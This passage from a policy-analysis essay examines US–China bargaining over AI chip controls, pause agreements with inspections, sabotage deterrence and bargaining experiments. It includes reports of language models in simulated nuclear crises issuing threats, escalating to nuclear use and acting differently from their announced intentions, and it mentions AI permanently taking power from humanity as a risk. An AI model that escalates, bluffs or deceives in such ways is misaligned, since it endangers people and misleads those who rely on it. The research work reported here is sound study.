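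A government could use chip restrictions to protect its security or as a bargaining threat, but it will find it hard to do both. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), American technology controls are at a crossroads between a "transactional approach" with China and robust enforcement. If the United States wants the restrictions for its own security, China will believe a threat to impose them but may doubt a promise to lift them. If the United States would rather sell the chips, China may wait for it to give in. China has some reason to try this, since Trump backed down in the trade war in 2025 after China retaliated, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

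Amodei's first two steps do not need China's consent, so it matters how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work. A slower American industry would give them less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American laboratories' computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

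If that is right, a United States that slowed down alone would be closer to the middle row of the table than the top one, and would have less need to throttle anyone. But it would also have less to offer China, which could benefit from the slowdown without signing an agreement.

### Sabotage and the promise of restraint

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence based on sabotage. They argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominance in AI would attack the rival's project, first with covert measures and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

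On their account, the disagreement point is a race that each side can stop the other from winning. If this lowers both fallbacks from 2 to 0 in the example, each country gains 4 units from the equal ceiling instead of 2. An equal fall in both fallbacks favours neither side, but it leaves both worse off if they fail to agree.

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so the threat is credible only if the attacker fears domination by its rival more. For example, an attacker might lose 30 units on average from retaliation and 100 units if its rival dominated it. If the attack were certain to succeed, the attacker should strike only if it puts the chance of domination without an attack above 30 per cent.

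Critics doubt that states would judge the danger so high, or judge it accurately. Analysts differ widely on how likely such preventive attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A state could easily attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

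Patell and Guest look for ways to make an attack less tempting. They use "trampling" to mean threatening another country's survival with overwhelming AI power, and ask how the United States could show that it would not trample its rivals even if it could.

They argue that this is easier when a rival has several doubts. The rival may be unsure whether AI can deliver decisive superiority at all, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to trample the rival. If the rival puts each chance at 60 per cent, assuming the ones before it hold, it sees about a 22 per cent chance of being trampled, which is below the 30 per cent at which it would attack. If it were certain of the first two, that chance would be 60 per cent, and the United States would have to halve the rival's estimate of how likely Washington is to trample it.

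Threats aimed at getting an agreement also need a promise. Suppose China accepts the equal ceiling but fears that the United States will later break out and win, leaving China with −4. If it puts the chance of this at r, the deal is worth

4(1 − r) − 4r = 4 − 8r

With a fallback of 2, China should refuse once r exceeds one in four. If the threat of sabotage lowers its fallback to 0, it should accept an r of up to one in two. A worse fallback can therefore lead China to agree despite more distrust. But if the threat also convinces China that the United States intends to dominate it, r rises and the threat may backfire.

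The most obvious way to make a promise believable is to ensure that breaking it would hurt whoever made it. A US president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would then risk a loss of reputation by breaking the vow. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

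They also identify two problems that powerful AI makes worse. First, costs that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, a country's intentions may change, either because a new government takes over or because the prospect of dominance changes the aims of current leaders. An aggressive government could also imitate a restrained one until it had the power to attack.

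Patell and Guest therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They also discuss measures the United States could begin sooner, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that govern how its AI systems behave, or changing the rules on who may use the most powerful ones. They think demonstrating restraint would be hard if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power alone, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

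Reassurance can also fail because the other side misreads it. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a disputed area to calm the Chinese team. The Chinese participants thought the move left the carrier better placed to attack and harder to hit. This is an organiser's account of a single exercise, but it suggests that a government should check how the other side would interpret a concession before making it.

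### How a pause shortens the time to respond

Some American analysts think China would sign a deal and break it. NIPP (2026), a US think tank, claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as low. The parties therefore also need a threat that works while the agreement is in force, because a threat made before signing cannot prevent later cheating.

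*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a 36-month pause agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The threat is that if inspectors catch one country secretly advancing, the other can restart its own programme.

Each country faces four possible outcomes, with the same payoffs for both:

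- If both keep to the pause, each gets 2.5.
- If both race, each gets 1. This is the disagreement point.
- If one secretly advances and the other does not respond in time, the one that advanced gets 3.2.
- The country that failed to respond gets 0.6.

Gan derives these numbers from the following assumptions. Survival is worth 1 unit to each country. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally if neither has full control. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2 and developing AI reduces it by 0.8. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

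The threat to restart is credible because racing gives the country that was cheated 1 unit instead of 0.6. The threat deters cheating only if inspectors are likely enough to find a breakout in time. A country caught cheating gets 1 instead of 3.2, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to lower its expected payoff to 2.5.

Inspectors have only as long as the follower would need to catch up with the leader. At the start this is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. In Gan's scenario, 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and this help decreases as the follower catches up.

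Let w be the number of months available, and m the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a secret programme existed. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is about 0.383. Each country pays 27m for inspections. Since a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions together require

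w ≥ 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months

But w shrinks during the pause, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. Computing power continues to double every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can do more research each month.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Each country's payoff after paying for inspections | Better than a race? |
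|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The limit comes at month 18.9. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

The payoff from an open race stays at 1 throughout the agreement, but a country that keeps its word can get back to it only if it discovers the other's cheating in time. If it finds out too late, it gets 0.6. Its fallback therefore becomes less secure as the agreement goes on, unless the countries pay for more inspections.

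The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
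| The follower would get 40 per cent of strategic control instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind | Never |

The 40 per cent case gives some support to Goldstein and Salib. A follower that expects a smaller share of control gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat, so a deal that locks it into second place is harder to keep as well as to sign.

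The last row complicates their argument about parity. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to start at the standard cost of inspections, though one could start at half that cost. A closer race may make both countries more eager for a deal while making cheating harder to respond to.

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss in itself. If all that mattered was who first built AI better than the top human experts, a breakout by the follower would fail, because in Gan's simulation the leader could stay paused for the full 36 months and still build it first, in month 39.6.

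The minimum level of inspection is also quite weak. It deters a government that weighs average payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A country that could not accept those odds would need more inspections, which would bring the end date forward. Even when the conditions for a pause hold, a race in which both sides distrust each other remains an equilibrium.

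The leading country could also pause alone. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. This falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, which uses up its whole lead, and to 27 per cent if both countries do. The main benefit of a deal is that both can pause for longer. A 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7 per cent.

These figures hold only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the 24-month pause leaves a 79 per cent risk, compared with 99 per cent in a race. The value of an agreement then depends much more on making the follower's own research safer.

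### Five-year and open-ended pauses

Gan wrote the model partly to test Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, trains AI only in audited data centres, and opens its research to the other. Inspectors count the chips.

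Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Announcing a longer pause does not raise the limit. When Gan doubled the planned length from 36 to 72 months in a version of the model with slower AI progress, the limit stayed at about month 19.

Plan A would therefore need cheaper inspections, a faster response or a larger gain from cooperating than the example assumes. It could also stop the growth of computing power. In Gan's equations, a secret programme becomes faster only because research capacity grows, so a firm cap on chips would prevent that speed-up. Counting chips would help to enforce the cap but would not limit growth on its own.

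*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips.

The draft describes a disagreement point in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity, which could plausibly lead to human extinction. This is a warning rather than a threat. If both governments believed it, nearly any enforceable limit would be better than no deal, but the warning alone gives little guidance on what each government should concede.

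Over decades, inspections would have to keep up with much larger changes than in Gan's 36-month example. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, even if chips were capped. The parties would need to tighten the limits as the technology changed, which would mean bargaining again from new fallbacks.

### Whose help the proposals need

A threat to throttle China's chip supply depends on other countries that sell chips or chipmaking machines. As in the earlier example of two sellers, each country may want another to lose the sales. The threat also depends on countries that host data centres. According to GZERO Media, the American chip rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

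CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only to concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match American capabilities, even if it has fewer chips overall than the United States. A restriction that halved China's total chip supply might therefore have little effect on its best laboratory and hardly change China's fallback if negotiations fail.

The proposals also differ in how well the parties could share the gains. A country cannot sell half of its lead in AI, but countries can develop AI together. In a separate essay, Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Both would have access to the leading systems, so neither would have to accept second place. The two countries would still need to agree on who controlled the laboratory.

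| Proposal | Would a party carry out the threat? | Whose help it needs | How well the parties could share the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling (Goldstein and Salib) | Likely if the US would otherwise fall behind, less so if China can retaliate | Other chip suppliers and countries that host data centres | Well under an equal ceiling, badly under a frozen lead |
| Pacing with export controls (Amodei) | The controls stay whatever China does | AI companies and democratic governments, then China | China gets lower risk but not an equal position |
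| Sabotage (Hendrycks and co-authors) | Only if fear of domination outweighs fear of war | None, though allies may face retaliation | Both avoid domination, with little else to divide |
| Plan A | Restarting must be better than staying paused | The US, China and inspectors whom both accept | Fairly well, through equal limits and open research |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Members must be willing to act against a breakout | Every country that could host a large secret programme | Everyone shares the safety, but some give up more AI than others |

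In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds. Pacing could make the gains easier to divide than a pause does, because governments can adjust the speed in small steps. But Leicht complains that nobody knows how to do this. Until governments can specify a rate and check it, they can't tell which deals are feasible.

### The case from shared interest

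Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would endanger both countries even if neither made threats. The country that started the race might lose it. Fear of falling behind, or faster automated warfare, might lead to war. Humans might also lose control of the AI, whichever country was ahead. This last danger changes the disagreement point most, because it removes much of the benefit of winning.

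This is another warning. If both governments believe it, each has more to gain from an agreement, and neither has had to threaten the other.

The case for a threat depends partly on what China would do without one. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, a throttling threat is based on the wrong fallback. Without a deal, the countries might have continued to develop AI at a moderate pace, and the threat could persuade China that it had to race. If NIPP is right about Beijing's intentions, however, restraint would give China time to catch up.

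The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also bases cooperation on self-interest, arguing for pacing talks between governments that do not trust each other. Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium* summarises a 2026 game-theory paper by Roussel and colleagues, who find that under certain conditions a country acting only for itself would prefer a moratorium to a race.

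Gan's numbers can illustrate one such condition. A country that secretly advances has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy 5 units, at a cost of 0.8, so its expected payoff is 3.2. If it believed that advancing alone carried a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 20 per cent, its expected payoff would fall to 2.5, the same as from keeping to the pause. At any higher risk it would not want to cheat, even without inspections.

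But both governments would have to believe this, and an optimistic one would still be tempted. The threat to restart is also weaker when a race would be very dangerous. When Gan uses the risks from the simulated scenario, which include an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so no amount of inspection can deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the standard cost of inspections, both countries would support the pause only from then until month 10.4.

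## Controlled experiments with people and with language models

Proposals for AI agreements depend on guesses about what each government would lose if talks failed. Gan, for example, had to choose values for survival and strategic control. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can change one party's fallback to see how much the agreement changes. Researchers have also begun to simulate negotiations between language models.

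### Two trucks and one road

In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known experiment on threats. Two players, Acme and Bolt, each drove an imaginary truck. A trip paid 60 cents, less one cent for every second it took. The trucks' shortest routes ran in opposite directions along the same one-lane road, so one truck had to let the other through. Each player could take a longer route, but would lose at least 10 cents on the trip. Players who took turns on the short road could both make a profit.

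Sixteen pairs played under each of three conditions. In the first, neither player could threaten the other. In the second, only Acme had a gate, which could block Bolt's truck. In the third, both players had gates. The players were women who worked for a telephone company. They made 20 trips for imaginary money and could not talk to each other. The table gives the average totals in cents.

| | No gates | Acme has a gate | Both have gates |
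|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | +122 | −119 | −407 |
| Bolt | +81 | −287 | −469 |
| Both together | +203 | −406 | −875 |

When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt but much worse than it would have done with no gates, and the players' combined total collapsed. *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) points out that both players were better off with one gate than with two. Adding a gate for Bolt left Bolt a further 181 cents worse off. In the chips and minerals example, by contrast, B gains half a unit by answering A's threat with one of its own.

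*The Face of Bargaining* reports the same order. Pairs had the most trouble agreeing when both could threaten and somewhat less when only one could. They maximised their payoffs only when neither could.

These losses would not occur in Nash's model, because the parties sign a binding deal before either carries out its threat. The truck drivers had no binding deal to sign, and they could announce a threat only by closing the gate, which carried it out. Their situation was closer to that of two governments that impose restrictions on each other without negotiating.

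Deutsch and Krauss later let the players talk, but most pairs said little, and it made little difference. When the experimenters required the players to talk, pairs with one gate did better, but pairs with two did not. The imaginary money may also have mattered. In 1966 Philip Gallo ran a version of the game in which pairs playing for real money did far better than the other pairs.

Threats do not always reduce the two sides' combined earnings. In a pricing game similar to the prisoner's dilemma, pairs who could send threats earned more than pairs who could send promises, and pairs who could send no messages earned the least. A written threat wastes nothing if it works, whereas a closed gate wastes time from the moment it closes. On this evidence, a government that wants a deal would do better to threaten a chip ban if talks fail than to impose one before negotiating.

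### Leaving the table

In 1989 Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the outside option principle, which holds that a party's option to leave affects the agreement only if it is worth more than what the party would get by staying. Two players took turns proposing how to divide £7, and the sum shrank by a tenth after each refusal. Depending on the condition, the second player could leave with nothing, £2 or £4.

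The outside option principle predicts that the second player gets about £3.30 when the option is worth nothing or £2, and £4 when it is worth £4. If the option worked like a disagreement payoff, the second player would get about £4.50 with the £2 option and about £5.50 with the £4 option. The results fitted the outside option principle much better. Most agreements were close to an even split when the option was worth nothing or £2, and the second player got a little over half when it was worth £4.

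That supports the earlier point that a permanent ban after failed talks may do less than a suspended licence. But people who liked even splits would have behaved in much the same way. They would have agreed on £3.50 each unless the second player could get more by leaving, in which case they would have offered just enough to prevent that. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) report that, after more than half a century of work, experimenters still disagree about whether strategic reasoning or a concern for fairness better explains the results.

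### How far agreements follow the fallback

Varying the disagreement payoffs over a wide range helps to tell the two explanations apart. With a fixed sum of money, the usual theories all predict that if one party's fallback rises by 1 unit, that party gets half a unit more from the deal and the other party half a unit less.

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain against a series of different opponents. The two players' fallbacks were unequal and were randomly redrawn each round, and both players knew both fallbacks and the sum they could divide. In one version of the game, each player made one demand, at the same time as the other, as in Nash's model. In the other version, they could exchange offers freely.

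The subjects responded only about half as much as the theory predicts, both to their own fallback and to their opponent's, so a change of 1 unit in either fallback moved the deal by about a quarter of a unit. The result was similar in both versions of the game and in early and late rounds, so practice did not remove it. In a working version of the paper, Anbarci and Feltovich (2011) report the same pattern with two different sums of money at stake, one four times as large as the other.

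Unequal bargaining power cannot explain the weak response. In the weighted Nash solution, A's gains from raising its own fallback by 1 unit and from lowering B's by 1 unit add up to 1, however strong A is, but in the experiment they added up to about a half. Anbarci and Feltovich also show that risk aversion does not explain the weak response, since under standard assumptions the effects would still add up to at least 1. A simple model in which people care about the other player's payoff fit the main results.

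The table applies the weaker response to the chips and minerals example.

| Who commits to restrict exports | Deal under Nash's solution | Deal with half the response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| A | (6, 4) | (5.5, 4.5) |
| B | (4.5, 5.5) | (4.75, 5.25) |
| Both | (5.5, 4.5) | (5.25, 4.75) |

Each party still gains from committing if the talks are sure to succeed, but the gains are half as large, while a breakdown would do as much damage as before. A now benefits from the exchange of threats only if the chance of a breakdown is below one in 13, instead of one in seven. Both parties would still make threats as long as the chance was below one in five.

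This calculation assumes that people react to a threat as they do to a fallback drawn at random, but they may not. Someone who would accept a slightly smaller share after drawing a low fallback might refuse it if the other player had lowered the fallback on purpose. A threat could then move the deal by less than a quarter of a unit, or prevent a deal.

### When one side would refuse an even split

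Agreements stay close to a 50–50 split, perhaps because it is easy to propose and defend. In some negotiations, though, one side would do better with no deal than with half. Suppose A and B can divide 10 units and have fallbacks of 2 and 6. B would reject an even split because 5 is less than its fallback, while Nash's solution gives A 3 and B 7.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, designed an experiment in which about a quarter of negotiations were like this. The subjects earned their fallbacks by doing a simple, repetitive task, which was meant to make them feel more entitled to use those fallbacks.

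| | Both sides could accept half | One side would lose by accepting half |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of simultaneous demands | Response far below the prediction | Larger, but still well below it |
| Free exchange of offers | Larger, but still below the prediction | About as predicted |

When players make demands simultaneously, one who asks for more than half risks making the demands incompatible and has no chance to revise. Exchanging offers reduces that risk. Subjects used their bargaining position about as fully as the theory predicts only when they could exchange offers and an even split was unacceptable to one of them.

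A threat lowers the target's fallback and often the threatener's too, so it cannot make either side refuse a split it would have accepted before. A country that wants more than half would need to improve its own alternatives, for example by finding another supplier.

A threat can, however, make an even split acceptable again. If A lowers B's fallback from 6 to 4 without worsening its own, Nash's solution raises A's share from 3 to 4. If people follow the theory closely before the threat but respond only half as much as it predicts once an even split becomes acceptable, A's share rises from 3 to 4.5. A threat against a party with a very good fallback may therefore achieve more than Nash's solution predicts, while a threat between equals may achieve less. In the earlier race example, a United States with a three in four chance of winning had a fallback of 5 and refused an equal ceiling worth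 4. A threat that reduced its fallback below 4 would make the ceiling acceptable again.

People sometimes accept an even split even when it is against their interest. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which one player's fallback was around 80 per cent of the money and the other's was close to nothing. Many pairs still divided the money equally. They bargained face to face and had to sign a record of their agreement together, so embarrassment may have played a part. In a 1985 experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer found that subjects exploited a strong position only if they thought they had earned it and the instructions made clear that exploiting it was acceptable.

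People also judge an unequal offer partly by whether an equal one was available. Armin Falk and colleagues let one player choose between two ways of dividing a sum of money and let the other player reject the choice. Players rejected a demand for 80 per cent of the money much more often when the alternative had been an even split than when it had been a demand for everything. Similarly, once somebody has proposed an equal ceiling on AI capabilities, a deal that freezes an American lead may look worse to Beijing, even if the payoff from it is the same.

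### Three parties and a vote

Anbarci and Feltovich wrote in 2017 that, despite the huge number of bargaining experiments, there had been very little research on disagreement outcomes in particular. Most studies that varied these outcomes were mainly about something else. A further complication is that in some experiments the players choose what happens without a deal, so the experimenter doesn't control it. In the trucking game, for example, players decided when to close a gate.

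Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg extended the question to larger groups in *Legislative Bargaining With Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (2018). In their model, the members of a group divide a sum. If they fail to agree in a round, the talks may break down and leave each with a different payoff. In their experiments, three players decided under either a unanimity rule or majority rule.

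In the model, a better fallback gets a member a larger share when everyone must agree, but it can leave the member worse off under majority rule. Suppose A makes the proposal and needs one more vote. B would accept 3 units, but C has a better fallback and wants 4. A gives B the 3 units in return for its vote, and C may get nothing. The experiments supported several of the model's predictions, but not all of them.

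The effect of a threat in a large negotiation may depend on the voting rule. If any two of three governments, A, B and C, could adopt a safety standard, a threat that lowered C's fallback to B's level could make C as attractive a partner as B and so leave C better off than before. If the standard needed everyone's consent, the same threat would leave C worse off.

### Thirteen actors and the 2022 chip controls

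In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) aimed mainly to build a benchmark that compares simulated politics with the public record. One case study covers the chip controls that the United States imposed in October 2022. It uses language models to play the US Commerce Department and China's chip makers, which cannot be brought into a laboratory.

The simulation had 13 actors, including the American and Chinese governments, American chip makers and AI laboratories, Chinese chip makers, laboratories and members of the public, and parties with ties to both sides, such as Taiwan, India, the European Union and foreign makers of chipmaking tools. For each actor, the researchers gave a model a summary of the actor's documented behaviour, its aims and the limits it would not cross. They ran the simulation on two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

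In the first exercise, the actors spent ten rounds trying to persuade each other, but positions changed only 1 time out of 370 with DeepSeek and 13 times out of 390 with Qwen.

The positions only partly followed nationality. The two American political actors wanted to expand the controls. Companies in both countries wanted to loosen them, as did the toolmakers, the European Union and India. China's government was content to keep the controls because they gave it a reason to build up its own industry. Taiwan also wanted to keep them, since its security depends partly on the rest of the world needing its factories. Actors that lobbied someone on the other side always chose the American company that sold the chips.

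In a second exercise, each actor first said what it would do alone and then proposed joint actions to partners of its choice, who could accept, reject or make a counter-offer. Over six rounds the actors formed 77 coalitions. Every actor joined at least one, but no coalition included both an American and a Chinese actor.

The actors built two rival supply chains instead. One had plans for a factory in Arizona that would not serve China, a packaging line shared by the United States and Taiwan, and common rules on exports of older chipmaking machines. The other had a $50 billion Chinese chip fund, a $20 billion fund for AI processors, and a joint effort on open AI models. The parties with ties to both sides joined the Western group. Companies in both countries had wanted looser controls, but they did not commit to anything together.

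Le and colleagues then told each actor to include a rival in its proposals. This time 37 of 72 coalitions crossed the line between the United States and China. The deals were fairly detailed:

- a category of less powerful chips that both sides could trade and verify;
- an exemption for older types of chip, with a joint research fund;
- access to markets in return for an end to retaliation;
- computing power in return for safety commitments.

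The last of these resembles the trade that Heim and O'Keefe proposed in 2024. None of the deals covered the most advanced chips.

The researchers attribute the jump from 0 to 37 to their instruction that the actors work with rivals. The exercise shows that the models can write such deals, but not that either government would prefer one to no deal, because the actors had no numerical payoffs and the researchers did not vary what would happen if they failed to agree. For the same reasons, the result cannot be compared with the half-unit shift that bargaining theory predicts.

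Other GPS-Bench tests give another reason for caution. Models had to predict whether a policy would help or harm each group. A single model that saw everything scored 0.77 out of a perfect 1. Splitting the task among separate actors lowered the score to 0.65, and three rounds of communication raised it only to 0.70. The simulated talks produced more detail about who might work with whom, but their forecasts were less accurate than the single model's.

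The detail in a simulation can also mislead. In another case, actors playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed that the two companies support an American research programme together. Both companies did support it, but through a government body alongside several others, with no separate deal between them.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Threats were much more prominent in the simulations that Payne ran at King's College London for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

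On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action did not have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, in which a model said what it would do if the other side took some step. The other side reduced its level of violence on the next turn in 77 cases (27 per cent). Opponents backed off about as often, 25 per cent of the time, after nuclear-level actions such as moving weapons forward. They did so less often after a model used a tactical nuclear weapon, though Payne gives the rate as 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

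These percentages alone do not measure how well threats worked, because that depends on how often the same models eased off when nobody had threatened them. A rate of 27 per cent after threats would suggest that threats helped if the rate without them were 10 per cent, but that they made matters worse if it were 40 per cent.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, and Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, and opponents came to discount them. Claude's actions matched its threats more closely, but its threats succeeded about as often, at 29 per cent compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claude made so few threats that this difference amounts to about one case.

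In bargaining theory, a credible threat should be worth more than an empty one. Payne found that the effect of credibility depended on what each model expected the other to do, and that it could lead to war or stalemate depending on how the models had behaved earlier. In games without a deadline, opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint, so they escalated against it, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. When two copies of Claude played each other, each judged the other credible, and they reached the nuclear level by turn 4. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also judged each other credible, but they played the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings.

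The twelve games with a deadline come closest to changing the fallback. In one, the side that held more territory after 15 turns would win all the disputed minerals, so a model that was behind at that point could not recover later. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline, although theory suggests that a party with a worse fallback should settle for less. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its average action rose from 78 to 200, and it won six of its eight games against other models. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell slightly.

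However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, some of which warned of invasion or a nuclear first strike. Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect cannot be fully separated from the rest of the scenario.

The models also had little to bargain over. Control of territory decided the games, so one side's gain was the other's loss, and a model that gave way moved closer to defeat. In Nash's theory, a threat changes the terms of a deal that both sides want, but these models could not sign a binding agreement that left both better off.

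Eight of the 30 options in Payne's study involved some concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The most conciliatory move any model made was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the instructions also discouraged concessions, which makes the result less surprising. Payne told the models in one scenario that their allies would desert them if they backed down, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

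### From the laboratory to governments

The experiments with people have the advantage that everyone knows the payoffs. Governments do not know theirs, and two sides that disagree about a fallback may each expect the other to give way. The weak response that Anbarci and Feltovich measured could therefore be too low or too high an estimate for governments. A government might ignore a fallback it does not believe in, or overreact to one it exaggerates.

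Laboratory subjects also tend to be students dividing small sums with strangers. Raising the stakes fourfold made little difference in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, but that is little evidence about a dispute over national security. A government negotiator is spending other people's money and may face critics at home who would not accept an even split as fair. But the same critics might punish a leader for giving in to a threat, which would make outcomes respond even less to threat points.

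Money is also the simplest case in theory, so these experiments cannot test bargaining at a corner of the frontier, where a small threat should have no effect under Nash's solution. If people prefer equal outcomes in general, they may hold on to a common safety standard even more firmly than Nash's solution implies. This is a guess, and testing it would require goods that the players could not divide or sell.

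In experiments with language models, the wording of the instructions can change the result. Payne notes that in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English. It asks whether cultural associations in another language could make a model more restrained, and cites earlier evidence that prompts in Arabic and English produce different value judgements.

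Le and colleagues replaced a bare description of each actor with a fuller account of what it wanted and feared, then asked the models whether each policy would help or harm that actor. When each actor answered alone, Qwen's score rose from 0.56 to 0.64, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Showing the models examples of what similar actors had done made the results more stable. Even with identical instructions, repeated runs on the smallest test disagreed on about a fifth of predictions.

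The models' training data may also describe the situations they are simulating. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B were trained on text that runs to about 2024, which may include accounts of how companies and governments responded to the controls of October 2022. When their simulated actors formed one bloc around the United States and another around China, the models could have been reproducing news coverage. Payne's models wrote about credibility and the value of seeming unpredictable in terms much like Schelling's. If a model behaves as Schelling would predict, it may have derived the logic itself or learned it from text influenced by his work.

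A more direct test would give two models a sum to divide, tell them what each would receive without a deal, and change one of those payoffs by a unit without changing the rest of the prompt. Researchers could repeat the test many times, in several languages, to see whether that model's agreed share changed by half a unit, as Nash's solution predicts, or by a quarter, as it did with people. They could then let the models choose their own threats. A model that had memorised the theory might give the textbook answer when the problem was presented as a table of numbers but a different answer when it was presented as a dispute over chips.

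## The record of sanctions and earlier disputes over standards

Governments have threatened to cut off trade hundreds of times since 1945, often with more at stake than players in a laboratory experiment. Political scientists have collected these cases, but they are harder to learn from than experiments because governments choose whom to threaten and when.

### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studied 174 sanctions cases between 1914 and 2000, divided into 204 observations. Each observation was scored from 1 to 4 on how far the sender (the government behind the sanctions) achieved its goal, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. The two scores were multiplied, and a result of 9 or more out of 16 counted as a success. Seventy observations, or 34 per cent, met that threshold.

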